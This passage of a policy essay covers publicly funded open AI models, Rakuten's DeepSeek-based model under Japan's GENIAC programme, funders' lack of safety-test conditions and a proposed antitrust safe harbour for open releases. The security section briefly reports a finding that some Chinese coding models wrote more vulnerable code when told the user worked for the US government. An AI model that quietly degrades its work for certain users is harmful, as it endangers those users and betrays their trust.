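The American award comes to about $30 million a year, including Nvidia's contribution. The FRONTIER Act would apply its strictest duties to developers that had spent at least $10 billion over three years, which is about 110 times the award's annual amount. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, over 30 times the whole five-year award. According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, NSF official Ellen Zegura said in January 2026 that the agency would be "priced out" at the very highest end, but that researchers had to stay within "shooting distance" of it to test ideas that might later work at scale.

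Computing power explains only part of the gap. By the formula used earlier, the main training run of the larger Apertus model took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable. The Swiss team chose a dense design, used only data it could publish, respected websites' opt-outs, and had less experience refining models after the main run. More processor hours would help such a team less than one would expect from the budget figures.

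The Tony Blair Institute concludes that building national models from scratch is often an inefficient use of money, because they soon fall behind. That is right if the aim is a strong general assistant. The argument is less persuasive for Ai2 or Apertus, whose main product is a model that scientists can examine in detail. Chinese laboratories do not release their models' data and training history.

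There is little evidence that publicly funded models are being adopted, and most of it comes from the developers. Ai2 points to researchers who used its models to find gaps in medical knowledge and to trace where reasoning abilities come from. The Indonesian technology group GoTo built a national-language model on SEA-LION. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%. The remaining 22.5% covers all other countries and includes models from commercial developers such as Mistral, so publicly funded models from Europe and the rest of Asia have at most a small share.

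### National models on Chinese weights

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, with about 700 billion parameters, and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a programme of the economy ministry (METI) and its research-funding agency, NEDO, funded part of the training. Rakuten (2026) described the model as "leveraging the best from the open source community" and did not name the source.

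Japanese users opened the configuration file of Rakuten's model and found that the model was DeepSeek V3. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, relaying a Chinese outlet, reported that Rakuten had also left out DeepSeek's licence notice and added it only after users complained. The MIT licence allowed Rakuten to modify the model and use it commercially, but keeping the notice is almost the only condition.

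Whether Rakuten met the funder's conditions is a closer question. In METI's *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, a planning note for the 2025 round that funded Rakuten, the ministry listed three kinds of eligible project:

- training a model from scratch;
- giving an existing model, Japanese or foreign, further pre-training, meaning more training on large amounts of general text;
- fine-tuning a model developed in Japan.

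Rakuten was therefore allowed to build on DeepSeek if it gave the model substantial further pre-training, but not if it only fine-tuned the model. Rakuten says it used its own Japanese and English data, and Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reports that the company improved the model by fine-tuning after first presenting it in December 2025. Neither account makes clear how much pre-training came before. The model also differs from the original plan, which was for a "lightweight" model with a better memory, according to RCR Wireless News' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*.

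METI planned to require recipients to tell the ministry, if it asked, which outside models they had used, but it did not plan to require public disclosure. Officials may therefore have known about the use of DeepSeek before the public learned of it from a configuration file.

The definition of a Japanese model is looser still. METI counts a model as domestic if the company or university that developed it is registered in Japan and has a development base there. On a literal reading, Rakuten AI 3.0 qualifies, so a later applicant could get public money just to fine-tune it, even though fine-tuning DeepSeek V3 itself would be ineligible. A ministry could close this gap by asking where the original weights came from.

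The other cases involve less concealment. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Japan's Abeja built a GENIAC-funded model on Alibaba's Qwen, but the model's name includes "QwQ32b", Alibaba's name for the base. Singapore's SEA-LION team trained its first models from scratch, then moved to foreign bases, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and put "Qwen" in the name of the version it built on Alibaba's model. South Korea was the strictest, and eliminated Naver partly because its entry used an image-reading component with weights from Qwen.

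METI did not tighten its eligibility rule after the Rakuten dispute, at least for the next round. A METI note from January 2026 already allowed further pre-training of foreign models, and in June the ministry selected 16 new projects (METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026)). Abeja received support again, this time for an agent that helps with vehicle maintenance.

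Building on a Chinese model was a defensible use of the grant. It gave Rakuten a far stronger starting point than it could have trained with the same money, and Rakuten claims cost savings of up to 90% when the model runs its own services (Rakuten (2025)). But Japan did not gain the ability to train such a model. If the programme is meant to build that ability, as METI's stated aims suggest, adaptation and training from scratch should have separate budgets and separate tests of success.

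Security is a better reason for concern than national pride. The Manhattan Institute cites Booz Allen's June 2026 finding that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the US government. Further training does not necessarily remove such a tendency. The Institute also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

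Some Japanese users objected that Rakuten's model mentioned China's claim to the disputed Senkaku Islands and listed the wartime crimes of Japan's Unit 731. These answers are weak evidence of propaganda, since China does claim the islands and the crimes are historical fact. A ministry could learn more by testing both the original model and Rakuten's version with CAISI's measure of agreement with official Chinese narratives.

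### Safety testing as a condition of funding

None of these funders appears to require a model to pass a safety test before its weights are released. METI planned to make GENIAC recipients report their performance regularly and publish benchmark results at the end, and it forbade training on the benchmark questions. Its listed conditions did not cover dangerous capabilities or safeguards. NSF's announcement of the Ai2 award did not mention safety testing. European recipients have duties under the AI Act, but those come from the law rather than the grant, and most of these models are too small to be classed as posing systemic risk.

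The omission has done little harm so far, because the funded models trail open models that anyone can already download. It is still a missed opportunity, because a funder has the most influence before training, when developers have to filter dangerous biology out of the data. The condition would need care in Ai2's case, since the project trains on scientific literature and aims to improve predictions of what proteins do. Removing too much would defeat the purpose of the award, so reviewers would have to agree with biologists on what to exclude. Funders could also pay for tests of a deliberately unsafe version, like those Thinking Machines ran.

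### The safe-harbour proposal

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposed offering legal protection, rather than money, in exchange for open models. Leading laboratories want to cooperate on security, such as by sharing information about attempts to distil their models, but competition law makes them cautious. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly about security problems. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market, possibly because of the same legal concerns, according to Lawfare.

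The laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that shields specified conduct from antitrust liability. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, any laboratory that used it would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation. The Institute argues that American companies build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular, so nobody can plan around the next one. Once weights are public, many cloud companies can host them, and competition among hosts pushes the price of using the models towards the cost of computing.

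The released models would have to outperform Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not harm the developers' intellectual property. The Institute concedes that there may be little room to meet all three conditions. Chinese open models are about four to seven months behind, so an American laboratory that published its model after three months would be ahead of them but would also give attackers new cyber abilities early. After eight months, the release would add little danger, but few companies would need it. The proposal works best if buyers will choose an American model that is only as good as the Chinese one, or if developers can publish versions with weaker cyber abilities, as Tencent did with Hy4.

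A laboratory that makes its money from a closed model would have a reason to want the open version to fail the evaluation, because it could then keep both its antitrust protection and its weights. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the laboratory to submit a weaker version within a fixed time. A lenient evaluator would do more harm than this incentive.

Open-source advocates object to such evaluations on principle. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which does not address this plan, argues that precaution burdens open models most and that society should block harm where it happens, for example by having DNA-synthesis companies control dangerous orders. This is a fair objection to a test that every open developer must pass, but it is weaker here because the laboratories would join voluntarily and would otherwise publish nothing.

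An agreement among rivals on when to release products can restrict competition, so the government would have to set the release schedule, or each laboratory would have to set its own. Regular free releases from OpenAI or Anthropic could also take customers from companies that specialise in open models, such as Reflection AI, and leave the market for open models dependent on firms that would rather sell closed ones.

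The hardest objection to answer is that legal protection shouldn't depend on releasing weights. If sharing warnings about attacks makes the public safer, Congress has little reason to deny protection to a laboratory that keeps its weights private, and a laboratory unwilling to release its weights will not share warnings. Congress could instead protect narrow exchanges about security threats unconditionally, and require open weights only in return for protecting broader cooperation, such as pooling computing power, where the companies gain more and the risk to competition is greater.
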